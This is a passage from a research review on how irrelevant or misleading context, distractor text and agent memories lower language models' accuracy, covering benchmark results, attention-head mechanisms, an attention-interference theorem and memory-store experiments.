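It is hard to predict which questions a model will answer worse when irrelevant text is added. The changes in one model barely correlated with those in another. Results tended to change more on questions that a model had been unsure about, but they were about as likely to improve as to get worse. Even 10 tokens of made-up words changed some answers. Zhang and colleagues also tried web pages, random tokens and earlier questions with their answers. The earlier questions and answers caused the most instability, probably because they looked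 most like the task.

The models in these main tests did little or no reasoning before they answered. Without reasoning, most of GPT-5.4's new errors on MMLU-Pro were slips in calculation. Even a little reasoning made its answers much more stable, but some questions still got much harder, including at the highest reasoning setting.

### Reasoning models

Lee and colleagues tested seven reasoning models on their eleven datasets, adding a random document, a random conversation, or text that a language model had written to resemble the question. The similar text hurt every model most, with losses of 22 to 30 points, compared with 5 to 21 for random documents. Gemini-2.5-Pro, for example, lost about 30 points with the similar text, 15 with a random conversation, and 7 with a random document.

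These averages are harmonic means, which give low scores much more weight than ordinary averages do. This exaggerates the paper's most striking figure, an 80.6% drop for the small model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Much of that drop comes from one tool-use test, where the model's score fell from 10.2 to 0.8. Its ordinary average fell 45%, from 48.5 to 26.8. For Gemini-2.5-Pro, the ordinary averages are 80.2 with no distractor, 74.2 with a random document, 67.3 with a random conversation and 57.0 with similar text, which is the same order as with harmonic means.

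The harm also depends on the task. Similar text cut Gemini-2.5-Pro's score from 84.0 to 33.0 on questions that require combining facts from several documents, but only from 87.7 to 83.2 on competition mathematics. A random conversation lowered the model's score from 84.4 to 53.7 on a test of whether it expresses a wish to survive, while similar text barely changed that score.

In Lee and colleagues' results table, Gemini-2.5-Pro scores 60.5 on a bias test with similar text and 90.0 with a random document. Yet they cite a fall from 94.0 to 60.5 as an example of random distractors making models answer in a more biased way.

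Models that could use a search tool and a calculator did better than the same models without them when there were no distractors, but worse when there were. Lee and colleagues think the models relied too heavily on the tools' output and carried early mistakes into later steps.

### Longer or shorter reasoning?

Lee and colleagues grouped their questions by how closely each one resembled its distractor. As the resemblance increased, models reasoned for longer and got fewer answers right, probably because a model has to examine a similar text to find out whether it matters.

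*Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) found that irrelevant text made reasoning shorter. The researchers put 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, labelled as old data, in front of 400 mathematics problems at International Mathematical Olympiad level.

| Model | Accuracy without the plays | With the plays | Change in length of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | −43% |
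| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | −32% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | −51% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 80.3% | −14% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | −21% |

The models didn't seem to mistake the Shakespeare text for part of the problem. In the reasoning that Rodionov and colleagues inspected, Qwen3-32B occasionally raised the possibility that a problem came from *Coriolanus*, then dismissed the play as irrelevant and continued.

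With the added text, the models mostly did less checking after reaching a possible answer. On an easier set of problems, Qwen3-32B reached its first possible answer after 698 tokens with the added text, compared with 797 without it, but then wrote only 1,677 more tokens instead of 2,624.

Rodionov and colleagues tested whether the irrelevant text itself caused the model to stop early. They took nearly finished reasoning, cut off the last 64 tokens and had the model write 64 new ones. The model finished its reasoning within those 64 tokens 21% of the time with no irrelevant text in the context, and 46% of the time with 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare. The reasoning before the cut was identical, so the difference must come from the added text.

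The added text also made the model more confident. When asked to rate the same partial reasoning, it chose the highest confidence level 62% of the time without the plays and 90% of the time with them.

Stopping early reduces accuracy most when the first answer is likely to be wrong, and most of the lost accuracy was on the medium and hard problems. But shorter reasoning doesn't always reduce accuracy much. Gemini 3 Flash Preview reasoned 74% less on GPQA questions when an unrelated problem came earlier in the conversation, but its accuracy fell only from 89.6% to 88.7%.

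Both findings can be true because the two groups made different comparisons. Lee and colleagues compared distractors that closely resembled the question with ones that didn't, while Rodionov and colleagues compared a large amount of irrelevant text with none. A model may reason less whenever there is a lot of irrelevant text, but still reason more about text that resembles the question than about other text. Lee and colleagues also found that output was slightly shorter when the distractor was longer, which fits this explanation.

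Irrelevant text probably has to resemble the particular question, not just share its subject, for the resemblance to matter. When Rodionov and colleagues replaced Shakespeare with mathematical lemmas and proofs, the two models they tested reasoned slightly less than they had with the plays. The lemmas were on the right subject but weren't written to look like part of the problem.

How much the reasoning shortens also varies between models. Zhang and colleagues found that with 10,000 tokens of made-up words and the highest reasoning setting, gpt-oss-120b's reasoning on MMLU-Pro was 20% shorter, while GPT-5.5's stayed about the same length. A proper test of the explanation would vary the similarity and the amount of text separately and include prompts with no added text.

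### An economics exam

A short distractor can do a lot of damage. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 models 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with and without a red herring, a passage that looks relevant but isn't needed. The typical problem was 226 words long, and the red herring added about 37. Each model answered every version five times. The red herrings lowered accuracy by an average of 12.3 percentage points, from about 59% to 46%, and 37 of the 38 models did worse.

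Akimitsu concludes that the ability to reason gives no protection:

| Type of model | Number of models | Accuracy without red herring | With red herring | Loss in points | Share of right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons by default | 17 | 66.5% | 55.1% | 11.4 | 17% |
| Can reason, but not by default | 16 | 54.9% | 42.1% | 12.8 | 23% |
| No reasoning mode | 5 | 44.3% | 30.4% | 13.9 | 31% |

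The difference between the groups' losses in points is small enough that it could be due to chance. But the reasoning models started with more right answers, so they lost a smaller share of them, as the last column shows. The last group has only five models, so reasoning could still have a modest benefit that the experiment missed. Akimitsu acknowledges that the result doesn't prove the groups are equal, but it does show that reasoning models still lose a lot.

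The errors were mostly in the reasoning itself. When Akimitsu asked for an explanation, the share of answers with correct reasoning fell by 12 percentage points, almost as much as accuracy did. The final answer still followed from the stated reasoning about as often as before, so someone who checked only whether the two were consistent would miss most of these errors.

The red herrings had no detectable effect on how long the models reasoned, so a relevant-looking distractor doesn't always lead to longer reasoning. The models also rated the altered problems 0.18 points easier on a ten-point scale, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

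Unlike Rodionov and colleagues, Akimitsu found the biggest drops in accuracy on problems the models had rated as easy. But models often failed the hardest problems even without a red herring, so adding one could do little to lower their accuracy. Once Akimitsu left out the problems a model usually got wrong anyway, the link between difficulty and the drop in accuracy was no longer statistically significant.

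Akimitsu has kept the problems private so that they don't end up in training data. That makes it harder for others to check that none of the red herrings changes the right answer.

### True memories that mislead

Memories can do harm even when they are accurate and related to the question. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *MemTrapBench*, built 1,050 long conversations that each end in a question the model can answer without the earlier messages. In one, the model has solved several puzzles by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing four numbers to make 24. The next puzzle has the numbers 4, 1, 1 and 1, and the solution needs a factorial:

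4! × 1 × 1 × 1 = 24

Gemini 3 Flash Preview found this solution without the conversation but missed it with the conversation included. The miss may be defensible, since the earlier puzzles suggest that only basic arithmetic is allowed. In a clearer example, a user angrily criticizes the model for recommending epinephrine to a child with a rare condition that makes the drug dangerous. The user later asks about a different, otherwise healthy child with a severe allergic reaction, and the model withholds epinephrine even though it is the right treatment.

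Wang and colleagues compared models' answers without memory to their answers with either the whole conversation or one of four memory systems. Another model rated each answer for correctness, format, relevance and efficiency, and the reported score is the average of the four ratings. Every method scored lower than no memory. Gemini 3 Flash Preview's score fell from 85.2 without memory to between 54.7 and 71.2 with it, and Qwen3-30B's fell from 81.8 to between 62.9 and 71.0.

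About a fifth of the conversations contain deliberately false claims, such as a harmless-sounding definition of a term that means "causing birth defects". With those conversations excluded, every memory method still scored 6 to 28 points lower than using no memory, so true memories also did harm.

Wang and colleagues chose questions that a model can answer without memory, so memory had little chance to help. Their results show how much harm memory can do when an old approach no longer fits, but they don't mean that memory is harmful overall.

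The particular content of the conversations caused most of the damage. When Wang and colleagues removed the user's abuse from conversations like the epinephrine one but kept the medical facts, correctness rose from 66% to 91%, close to the 92% without memory. In another test, where the user moved on to a new task, correctness was 98% after a harmless conversation and 45% after one that set up a misleading habit.

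### Length or content?

Longer input can harm reasoning even when the added text contains nothing misleading. Du and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, found that models did worse on longer inputs even when the extra text was only blank space. Accuracy also fell when they prevented the models from attending to anything except the relevant text.

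The subject of irrelevant text may hardly matter when the text is very long. On the olympiad problems, gpt-oss-120b lost 9.8 points with Shakespeare in its context and 10.3 with the mathematical lemmas. Qwen3.5-27B lost 6.7 points with Shakespeare and 6.5 with the lemmas.

When the content is misleading, however, even a small amount can cause most of the harm. When Wang and colleagues kept only a quarter of the history in some of the conversations where the user changes tasks, the average score was 36.0, compared with 92.3 without memory and 31.1 with the full history. Akimitsu's red herrings were only about 37 words long, but on average they lowered accuracy by more than 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare did for any of the five models on the olympiad problems. This comparison is rough because the tasks and models were different, but it suggests that a short context isn't necessarily safe.

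### The losses side by side

Only figures from the same study are directly comparable, because tasks and starting accuracies differ between studies. A 10-point loss is more serious for a model that starts at 40% than for one that starts at 80%. Lee and colleagues use harmonic means, and Wang and colleagues use a quality score that covers more than correctness. Most of the ranges run from the least to the most affected model, but Akimitsu's figure is an average over 38 models.

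| Irrelevant text | Task | Models | Loss in points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One slightly distracting passage | Factual questions | 7 open models | 0.5 to 5.4 | Amiraz and colleagues |
| One highly distracting passage | Factual questions | 7 open models | 5.9 to 11.5 | Amiraz and colleagues |
| Two or four random documents | Questions about long documents | 3 models | −0.4 (a gain) to 3.7 | Luo and colleagues |
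| Two or four similar documents | Questions about long documents | 3 models | 0.7 to 6.2 | Luo and colleagues |
| 10,000 tokens of made-up words | Four benchmarks | 8 models, with little or no reasoning | −8.5 (a gain) to 5.9 | Zhang and colleagues |
| A random document | Eleven datasets | 7 reasoning models | 5.4 to 20.8 | Lee and colleagues |
| A random conversation | Eleven datasets | 7 reasoning models | 9.4 to 17.1 | Lee and colleagues |
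| Text written to resemble the question | Eleven datasets | 7 reasoning models | 21.8 to 29.8 | Lee and colleagues |
| 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare | Olympiad mathematics | 5 reasoning models | 2.5 to 9.8 | Rodionov and colleagues |
| A red herring of about 37 words | Graduate economics | 38 models | 12.3 on average | Akimitsu |
| Misleading memories, mostly true | Questions that need no memory | 2 models, 5 memory methods | 10.8 to 30.5 | Wang and colleagues |

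## What happens inside a model when irrelevant text lowers its accuracy?

When irrelevant text lowers a model's accuracy, words from that text gain support as possible answers, and the correct answer often loses some of its own support. Researchers can explain the first change fairly well but the second only in part.

Kukreja and colleagues follow both changes in the unfinished sentence "The capital of Germany is", with and without "Computers are useful" in front of it. Before writing the next word, a model converts the logits (raw scores) of all the words it knows into probabilities:

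P(Berlin) = e^(logit of "Berlin") / (sum of e^(logit) over all words)

The irrelevant sentence "Computers are useful" lowers the logit of "Berlin" by 1.1. Lowering every logit by the same amount would leave the probabilities unchanged, so the drop matters only if the logits of rival words drop less. The table shows averages over many factual questions. The "lead" is the correct answer's logit minus the logit of its strongest rival.

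| Model | Short unrelated sentence: logit | Lead | Unrelated paragraph: logit | Lead | Answer stated: logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.45 | −0.28 | −1.88 | −1.20 | +0.77 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.71 | −0.11 | −1.57 | −0.73 | +0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.52 | +0.33 | −0.48 | −0.79 | +0.96 |
| Pythia-6.9B | −0.53 | −0.53 | −1.23 | −0.90 | +0.69 |
| GPT-2 XL | −0.38 | −0.32 | −1.72 | −1.26 | +0.68 |

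In Llama, a short unrelated sentence lowers the correct answer's score, but most of that drop is harmless because the strongest competing answer's score falls nearly as much. A paragraph of about 100 tokens does more harm. In Qwen, a short unrelated sentence slightly helps.

A model builds these scores in layers. At each position in the text, it keeps a long list of numbers, and every layer adds to these numbers. Attention heads add information from other positions, and small networks called MLPs add information based on what is already at that position. The model computes the logits from the final list at the last position, here the word "is". Because that list is a sum, researchers can calculate how much each head directly adds to the score of "Berlin". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this method direct logit attribution. It doesn't show whether a head's output affects the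 answer through later layers, so researchers also change the output and see how the answer changes.

### Words that merely appear in the context

Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, found that a model gives a higher logit to almost any word that has already appeared in its context, an effect they call contextual entrainment. It happened in all five models they tested, even when the context was one random word, such as "Promotion" before a question about the color of mangoes. False statements had a stronger effect than true ones.

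The words usually started with a probability between 0.001% and 0.1%, and the context could raise it 10 to 100 times. Even a rise from 0.1% to 10% lowers every other word's probability by only about a tenth. If "Berlin" had 80%, it would still have 72%.

Niu and colleagues then looked for the heads responsible. They trained an on-off switch for each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B, rewarding a larger gap between the correct word and the distracting one and penalizing the number of heads switched off. For questions about capitals, this method selected 36 heads. A distracting sentence about another country raised the wrong capital from about 1,757th to 38th among the possible next words, and switching off the 36 heads lowered it to 1,290th. Switching them off also reduced accuracy on tasks such as translation and spelling correction, but by at most about three points. However, the correct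 capital ranked first throughout, so in this test copying hardly ever changed the model's top answer.

The search picked a different set of heads for each type of fact, ranging from 30 heads for languages to 110 for products and their makers. Niu and colleagues concluded that the heads are specific to the type, but later work suggests that they are partly shared across types. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, compared searches on 19 types of fact in the same model. Switching off 80 heads found by searching all types together worked about as well as switching off 80 found by searching only the type being tested.

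### From "Computers" to a weaker "Berlin"

Copying raises the score of "Computers", but it doesn't explain why the score of "Berlin" falls. Kukreja and colleagues found no sign that the irrelevant sentence disrupts what the model knows about Germany. The MLPs add practically the same related information at the word "Germany" whether or not the irrelevant sentence comes first. They also add associations at the word "Computers", as if that word mattered to the question.

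Some heads then copy "Computers" to the last position. To check that these heads copy, Kukreja and colleagues replaced the information at one source word with information from another while keeping the attention weights fixed, and the heads' output shifted toward the new word. Many copying heads continue a repeated pattern, promoting "B" after "A B … A". Without the repetition, the heads in this study kept 7% to 26% of their effect, so some of their copying does not depend on a repeated pattern.

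Other heads, in the middle layers, attend to the kind of answer the question needs. They gave about 1% of their attention to unrelated filler, compared with 19% to 27% to a correct answer in a matching sentence. They therefore mostly avoid "Computers", but support for "Berlin" still falls.

To find where the support goes, Kukreja and colleagues gave each head an intrusion score:

score = average of [ a × max(0, c₀ − c₁) ]

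Here a is the head's attention to the irrelevant text, and c₀ and c₁ are its contributions to the correct answer without and with that text. A head scores highly if it attends to the irrelevant text and contributes less to the correct answer when that text is present. The paper calls the 20 highest-scoring heads in each model intrusion heads. In four of the five models, at least 14 of these heads are in the last third of the layers.

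They then split each head's output into the part from the irrelevant text and the part from everything else. The part from the irrelevant text was close to zero, whereas it would have been negative if "Computers" worked directly against "Berlin". In Pythia, a group of 20 such heads contributed 0.66 less to the correct answer. The parts from the subject ("Germany"), the relation ("capital") and the last word fell by 0.28, 0.23 and 0.15, which accounts for the whole loss.

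Because attention weights add up to one, attention to "Computers" leaves less for something else. This probably explains only part of the loss. In Llama, the share going to the irrelevant sentence rose by nine percentage points, but eight of those came from a marker at the start of the text rather than from the question. The heads still attended to the question about as much as before but extracted less information from it.

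The copying heads seem to have little effect on the correct answer's logit. In four models, Kukreja and colleagues deleted everything that eight copying heads had taken from the irrelevant sentence, and the logit changed by less than 0.1.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, provide separate evidence that copying is only part of the problem. They put a true but irrelevant fact before each question, such as "Paris is part of France" before a question about Tokyo. Across six models, this lowered accuracy from 77.5% to 60.7%. Switching off heads chosen for each type of fact removed nearly all of the models' tendency to repeat the sentence, but accuracy rose only to 62.1%. Switching off the heads also lowered accuracy without the irrelevant fact to 70.7%. With the heads off, adding the fact therefore still lowered accuracy by 8.6 points, about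 half of the original 16.8-point drop.

The intrusion heads may also differ from the heads that Niu and colleagues found. In Llama, none of the top 20 intrusion heads is among the 36 heads for capitals. This is weak evidence, because two random sets of these sizes would share no heads about half the time. Their locations are stronger evidence, since 17 of the 20 intrusion heads are in the last third of the layers, compared with only 3 of the 36 heads for capitals.

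### Three ways to restore the answer

Kukreja and colleagues first tried a broad repair, replacing the output of all attention heads in the middle third of the layers, at the last position, with the output from a run without any context. In four models, this restored 41% to 90% of the logit the correct answer had lost. But when the context was helpful, the same replacement removed 45% to 87% of the benefit. Qwen lost only 33% of the benefit, but the repair didn't reliably help it with the irrelevant paragraph. Merely stopping the middle heads at the last position from reading the context raised the logit by at most 0.17, so most of the harm reaches those heads some other way.

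The second repair affects only about ten heads per model, roughly 1% of the total. Kukreja and colleagues chose intrusion heads that the model doesn't also rely on to find helpful information and, at the last position, blocked them from attending to the context. The attention they would have given the context goes to the rest of the text. If a head gave 20% of its attention to the context, its attention to everything else is multiplied by 1 / 0.8 = 1.25.

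This mask recovered an average of 57% of the lost accuracy on two sets of arithmetic problems, HotpotQA (questions that need facts from two passages) and PubMedQA (questions about medical abstracts). A search using simple factual questions identified the ten heads, and searches using the other tasks found nearly the same ones. Blocking 20 heads, including some that the model needs for helpful context, recovered only about 31%.

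The overall recovery of 57% covers results that vary widely. With eight irrelevant paragraphs in HotpotQA, the mask raised Llama's accuracy from 18% to 47%, compared with 68% when there were no irrelevant paragraphs. With four, it didn't help Llama and lowered Qwen's accuracy from 50% to 46%. For PubMedQA, the main result is a recovery of 63%, but an appendix that averages over more conditions gives 45%. Using that figure would lower the overall recovery to about 52%.

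It is also unclear why the mask works. The mask raised Llama's correct-answer logit by only about 0.01 on the short factual questions that Kukreja and colleagues used to find the heads, a tiny fraction of the amount by which irrelevant text lowers it. The heads may matter more in longer tasks, or for a different reason.

When the context contained only helpful information, blocking a similar set of 20 heads lowered the probability of the correct answer by at most about 2% of its value. Blocking heads that specialize in finding answers in the context lowered it by 7% to 17%. *Mechanistic Attention Guidance for Agent Memory Refinement* (2026) reports that blocking five or ten of these answer-finding heads removed much of an agent's benefit from retrieved memories, while blocking random heads had little effect.

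But real contexts usually mix helpful and irrelevant text. When both were present, blocking the 20 heads from the whole context made the correct answer less likely in three of the five models. To avoid this, a system would have to identify which text is irrelevant.

The third repair recovered 97.6% of the lost accuracy. At each step of writing the answer, Kukreja and colleagues replaced the model's entire list of numbers at the last position with the list from a run without the distractors. This is not usable in practice because it requires running the model on the same input without the irrelevant text, and that run already produces an answer. If the replacement came from a run with no context, it would presumably erase most of the benefit of helpful context too. The high recovery is also weak evidence of where the harm begins, because in Llama the replacement happens at layer 30 of 32,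 when the model has nearly finished processing.

### When switching off heads hides the right answer

Switching off heads can raise a model's accuracy without making it ignore irrelevant text. Hong, Son and colleagues (2026) show this in *EXCISE* with medical exam questions. They added a sentence hinting at a wrong answer to each question. For example, when one wrong option was "teardrop cells", they added that the patient's aunt has a parrot with teardrop-shaped feathers. They switched off heads chosen by a version of Niu's method, averaging over four models.

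| What the added sentence hints at | No change to the model | Heads switched off | Sentence blocked in every head |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong answer | 40.8% | 58.8% | 64.4% |
| The correct answer | 78.5% | 32.9% | 65.0% |

Blocking the sentence gives about the same accuracy in both cases, as expected if the model ignores the hint. Switching the heads off instead makes the model avoid whatever answer the sentence points to, even when that answer is right. The training probably encourages this, since it rewards making the hinted option less likely. Zheng and Shi saw a similar effect, in which their masks moved the model further away from the distracting answer than the distracting sentence had moved it toward that answer. The ten-head mask blocks reading instead of deleting a head's whole output, so it may not have this problem, but Hong and colleagues didn't test for it.

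A model can have the information it needs to reject an irrelevant sentence and still use that sentence in its answer. On questions where the added sentence turned a right answer into a wrong one, the model's internal representation of that sentence was the least similar to the rest of the case 78% to 93% of the time. Llama's written reasoning described the parrot as a red herring but then used it as a clue, and the final answer was wrong.

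### Larger models and longer reasoning

The Intrusion Pathway experiments mostly used base models with about seven billion parameters, which have not been trained to follow instructions. That training may greatly change the effect of irrelevant text. In Liu and Chu's experiments, an irrelevant fact lowered the base models' accuracy by 13 to 49 points, while the change in the instruction-trained versions ranged from a 7-point loss to a 1-point gain. Instruction training may also change which ten heads are selected. Only six of Llama's ten were selected again in its instruction-trained version. In that version, the mask slightly lowered the correct answer's logit after an irrelevant paragraph.

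Model size also matters, but its effect depends on the text. An earlier paper from the same group, *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026), compared models from 111 million to 13 billion parameters. A false statement raised the logit of its wrong answer by 9.69 in the smallest model and 2.30 in the largest, while a random word raised its own logit by 0.82 in the smallest and 1.97 in the largest. Larger models were therefore less affected by false claims but more likely to copy meaningless words.

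The best evidence from a larger model is Qu and Gomes's study of word problems in Llama-3.3-70B. They traced the errors to the planning stage, which ends around layer 36 of 80, before the numbers from the problem enter the plan at about layer 40. Some attention heads that read the irrelevant clause push toward the wrong plan, and others push against it. Strengthening the second group by a single factor fixed about half of the failures. Switching off either group made accuracy collapse on problems the model normally solves, so the model also needs these heads to solve problems correctly.

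Kukreja and colleagues tested their mask on written-out reasoning in only two models and on one set of grade-school arithmetic problems. Nobody has shown that it helps with the long reasoning of current models.

### Competition or inhibition?

Answers compete in the copying part of the process because the probability formula divides the strength of one answer by the total strength of all of them, as the rule by Poirier and colleagues does for human memory. When "Computers" gets stronger, "Berlin" gets a smaller share even if its own strength is unchanged.

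The weakening of "Berlin" only slightly resembles inhibition. Inhibition is supposed to weaken competitors for a while, but here the target loses support, and a new prompt without the irrelevant sentence restores it. Kukreja and colleagues also found that the irrelevant text does little to reduce support for the correct answer directly. The model results therefore don't help settle the dispute about inhibition in people.

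"Computers" is also not a competitor in the psychologists' sense, and unrelated words did little harm in Wickens's experiments. Niu and colleagues state that their term "entrainment" implies no connection to human cognition.

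## How does the harm grow with the size of the memory?

The harm grows mainly with the number of items that match the question, and much less with the total number of items. Any growth could in principle do some harm, though, because a model divides a fixed amount of attention among the items in its context, and a larger set of distractors is more likely to include a strong one.

Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, turn this argument into a theorem. They imagine an attention head that gives a score to one target and to each of N distractors. The target's score can't exceed some fixed value γ. The distractors' scores vary at random around zero, following a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The head then converts the scores into shares of attention:

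target's share = e^(S/τ) / [ e^(S/τ) + e^(Z₁/τ) + … + e^(Z_N/τ) ]

Here S is the target's score, Z₁ to Z_N are the distractors' scores, and τ (the temperature) sets how strongly attention favors high scores. Ghaffari and colleagues assume that a model that gives the target less than a share ρ of its attention is right no more often than a base rate a₀, such as its accuracy when guessing.

One strong distractor is enough to push the target's share below ρ. This happens whenever the distractor's score exceeds the cutoff

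b = γ + τ · ln((1 − ρ) / ρ)

If the model needs half of its attention on the target, the logarithm is zero and the cutoff is simply γ. A single distractor stays below the cutoff with probability Φ(b/σ), where Φ is the portion of a bell curve that lies below a given point. If the scores are independent, all N distractors stay below it with probability Φ(b/σ)^N. Accuracy therefore has a ceiling:

accuracy ≤ a₀ + (1 − a₀) · Φ(b/σ)^N

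Suppose the cutoff is three standard deviations above the average distractor and guessing never works. Each distractor then stays below the cutoff with probability 0.99865. The ceiling falls from about 0.87 with 100 distractors (0.99865^100) to about 0.26 with 1,000 (0.99865^1000).

| Distractors (N) | Ceiling with the cutoff at 3σ | Cutoff needed for a ceiling of 87% | √(2 ln N) |
|---|---|---|---|
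| 10 | 99% | 2.2σ | 2.1 |
| 100 | 87% | 3.0σ | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 26% | 3.6σ | 3.7 |
| 10,000 | almost 0% | 4.2σ | 4.3 |

The last column is the theorem's rule for large N. To keep accuracy steady, the target's margin over the average distractor has to grow roughly like σ√(2 ln N). This growth is slow, since going from 100 distractors to 10,000 requires a margin only 40% larger. Adding distractors is therefore much less harmful to a model that can increase its margin a little than to one whose margin is fixed.

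The ceiling is also generous, because it only counts cases where a single distractor outscores the target. Many weak distractors can together have the same effect. If σ and τ are both 1, a target with a score of 3 adds e³, or about 20, to the sum in the formula, and the average distractor adds about 1.65. Twelve ordinary distractors then receive about half of the attention. Ghaffari and colleagues mention this combined effect but don't include it in the ceiling.

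Ghaffari and colleagues make strong assumptions. A real model has many heads and layers, a question may need several facts, and the scores of sentences from one text are hardly independent. Most importantly, the theorem assumes that every distractor is equally likely to score high. Sentences about the weather may have practically no chance of outscoring the one that contains a user's phone number, however many of them there are. Ghaffari and colleagues therefore define N as the number of "effective" distractors, meaning those with a realistic chance of scoring close to the target. This makes the theorem more plausible but harder to test, because nobody can count the effective distractors in advance. Gardiner made much the same complaint about cue overload.

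### Which distractors count?

Ghaffari and colleagues checked some of these assumptions by measuring attention in two small models. Neither model's scores exactly followed a bell curve. In Llama-3-8B, the highest distractor score averaged 2.29 standard deviations above the typical one with 20 distractors and 2.96 with 100, close to the 2.45 and 3.04 that √(2 ln N) gives. But that formula is accurate only for very large N. The highest of 100 scores from a true bell curve would average about 2.5, so the close match is weaker evidence than it seems. Still, the highest score rose with N, as the theorem requires.

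The rise did not change the answers, at least with harmless filler. The other model, Gemma-3-4B, found a secret code every time among up to 400 unrelated sentences. It also found the code every time when up to 100 other sentences contained numbers with a different label, such as "backup code".

It failed when other sentences had exactly the same wording as the target and a different number. Ghaffari and colleagues kept the total at 50 distractors and varied how many of them were such decoys, with 15 trials for each number:

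| Decoys among 50 distractors | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 35 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 67% | 33% | 40% | 7% | 13% | 7% | 7% | 0% |
| Expected from random guessing | 100% | 50% | 33% | 25% | 17% | 9% | 5% | 3% | 2% |

The second row is not in the paper. If the wording is identical, the model can't tell from the prompt which code is right and can only guess among the candidates. The results are close to what guessing would produce. So this test provides little evidence about whether attention fails under pressure, but it clearly shows that, of the distractors, only the decoys mattered.

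A test on GPT-4o is harder to interpret. The model had to find a fact among 100 to 1,000 sentences, mostly from a novel, with several decoys mixed in that gave other values. It got 10 out of 10 right with 100 sentences, and 8 out of 10 with each of 300, 500 and 1,000. All the wrong answers were decoys. Ghaffari and colleagues see this as initial support for the theorem, but with so few trials there may be no decline. Six errors spread at random among the 40 trials would all land in the three longer conditions about 15% of the time.

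The plateau at 80% doesn't fit the theorem well either, if N is the number of sentences. Accuracy should then keep falling towards the rate of lucky guesses, but the fitted curve levels off at 78%, far too high for guessing among several values. The plateau makes more sense if the number of decoys stayed the same while the filler grew, which seems to be how the test was designed.

To see what makes a distractor effective, they then fixed the context at 300 records, or about 20,000 tokens, and changed only the type of distractor. For one question, the models had to name the castle of Stannis Baratheon, a character in *A Song of Ice and Fire*. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 were right every time when the other records were about unrelated objects or other facts from the same fictional world. When every record had the form "X's castle is Y", with a different character in each, Claude's accuracy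 fell to 88.9% and GPT-4.1's to 96.7%. When the characters also shared the surname Baratheon, Claude's accuracy was 100% and GPT-4.1's was 98.3%.

Similar names did less harm than different ones, which is odd because those records had the same format too. Ghaffari and colleagues suggest that the first name still identified the right record, but the full name did so just as well when the names were different. The difference may be due to chance. Claude made four errors in 36 valid answers with different names and none in 32 with similar ones, and about a third of its calls had failed for technical reasons. GPT-4.1 always cited the right record, even when its answer was wrong, so its few errors weren't failures to find the evidence.

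### Stores that grow around the same evidence

In these experiments the model reads everything. A memory system searches its store first, so a larger store can also do harm by keeping the target out of the context. Shao and colleagues test this with two sets of questions about past conversations. LongMemEval, by Wu and colleagues, tests whether a chat assistant can answer from a user's earlier sessions. LoCoMo, by Maharana and colleagues, tests the same ability on very long dialogues that run over many sessions.

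Each question starts with a store that contains only the sessions needed to answer it, on average 1.2 sessions and 4,200 tokens. Shao and colleagues then add as many as 400 irrelevant sessions, each a complete conversation, which brings the store to about a million tokens. An agent succeeds if it answers correctly after at most two calls to its memory. The table gives the success rate on LongMemEval with 0 and 400 irrelevant sessions for three sizes of Qwen3.

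| Memory system | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiCoMemory | 53.5% → 52.2% | 78.6% → 78.5% | 81.4% → 80.1% |
| OpenClaw | 58.0% → 45.5% | 63.5% → 58.0% | 74.0% → 69.5% |
| HippoRAG | 78.2% → 58.2% | 82.6% → 63.5% | 84.8% → 68.8% |
| Mem0 | 43.6% → 13.0% | 37.6% → 7.0% | 23.2% → 16.8% |
| MemOS-Tree | 41.0% → 1.6% | 42.0% → 2.4% | 68.4% → 26.6% |

No single curve relates harm to the size of the memory, because the same 400 sessions barely affected one system's performance but eliminated almost all of another's. HippoRAG lost 16 to 20 points, even though it had the gentlest slope of the three retrievers in the fan experiment by Guo and colleagues. It searches once and returns a fixed number of passages, so the agent can't search again if the evidence isn't among them. Qwen3-8B lost 20 points with HippoRAG, more than eight of them in the first 100 sessions.

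LiCoMemory lets the agent search in several steps, and the two larger models used this well enough to keep their accuracy at about 80%. Qwen3-8B did poorly with it from the start because it often exceeded the limit of two calls, not because the store grew. Without that limit, it got 63.1% right with 400 irrelevant sessions, more than the 58.2% it reached with HippoRAG. But extra calls don't always help, since raising the limit to six hardly improved MemOS-Tree's results with the two smaller models.

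On LoCoMo, the same 400 sessions lowered the success rates of HippoRAG and LiCoMemory by only 0.7 to 3.2 points. Each rate has a margin of error of up to six points, so these drops could be due to chance.

The sessions counted as irrelevant because nobody had marked them as evidence for the question. Shao and colleagues point out that some may still be on a similar topic and compete with the evidence. A larger store probably also contained more of these competing sessions, so the experiment can't separate their effect from the effect of size.

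### Unrelated, repeated and conflicting memories

Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Memory Interference in Continual LLM Agents*, do separate them. In their travel-planning tasks, a traveler's preference changes and the agent has to use the new one. A search passes only the three best-matching memories to the model. With no extra memories, the agent used the new preference 84% of the time. Ding and colleagues then added eight memories of one kind:

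| Eight added memories | Loss with keyword search | Loss with dense search |
|---|---|---|
| Same style and length, without changing the preference | 0 points | 4 points |
| About other people or matters | 2 points | 18 points |
| Repeating the old preference | 34 points | 46 points |
| Giving a conflicting value for the same preference | 50 points | 44 points |

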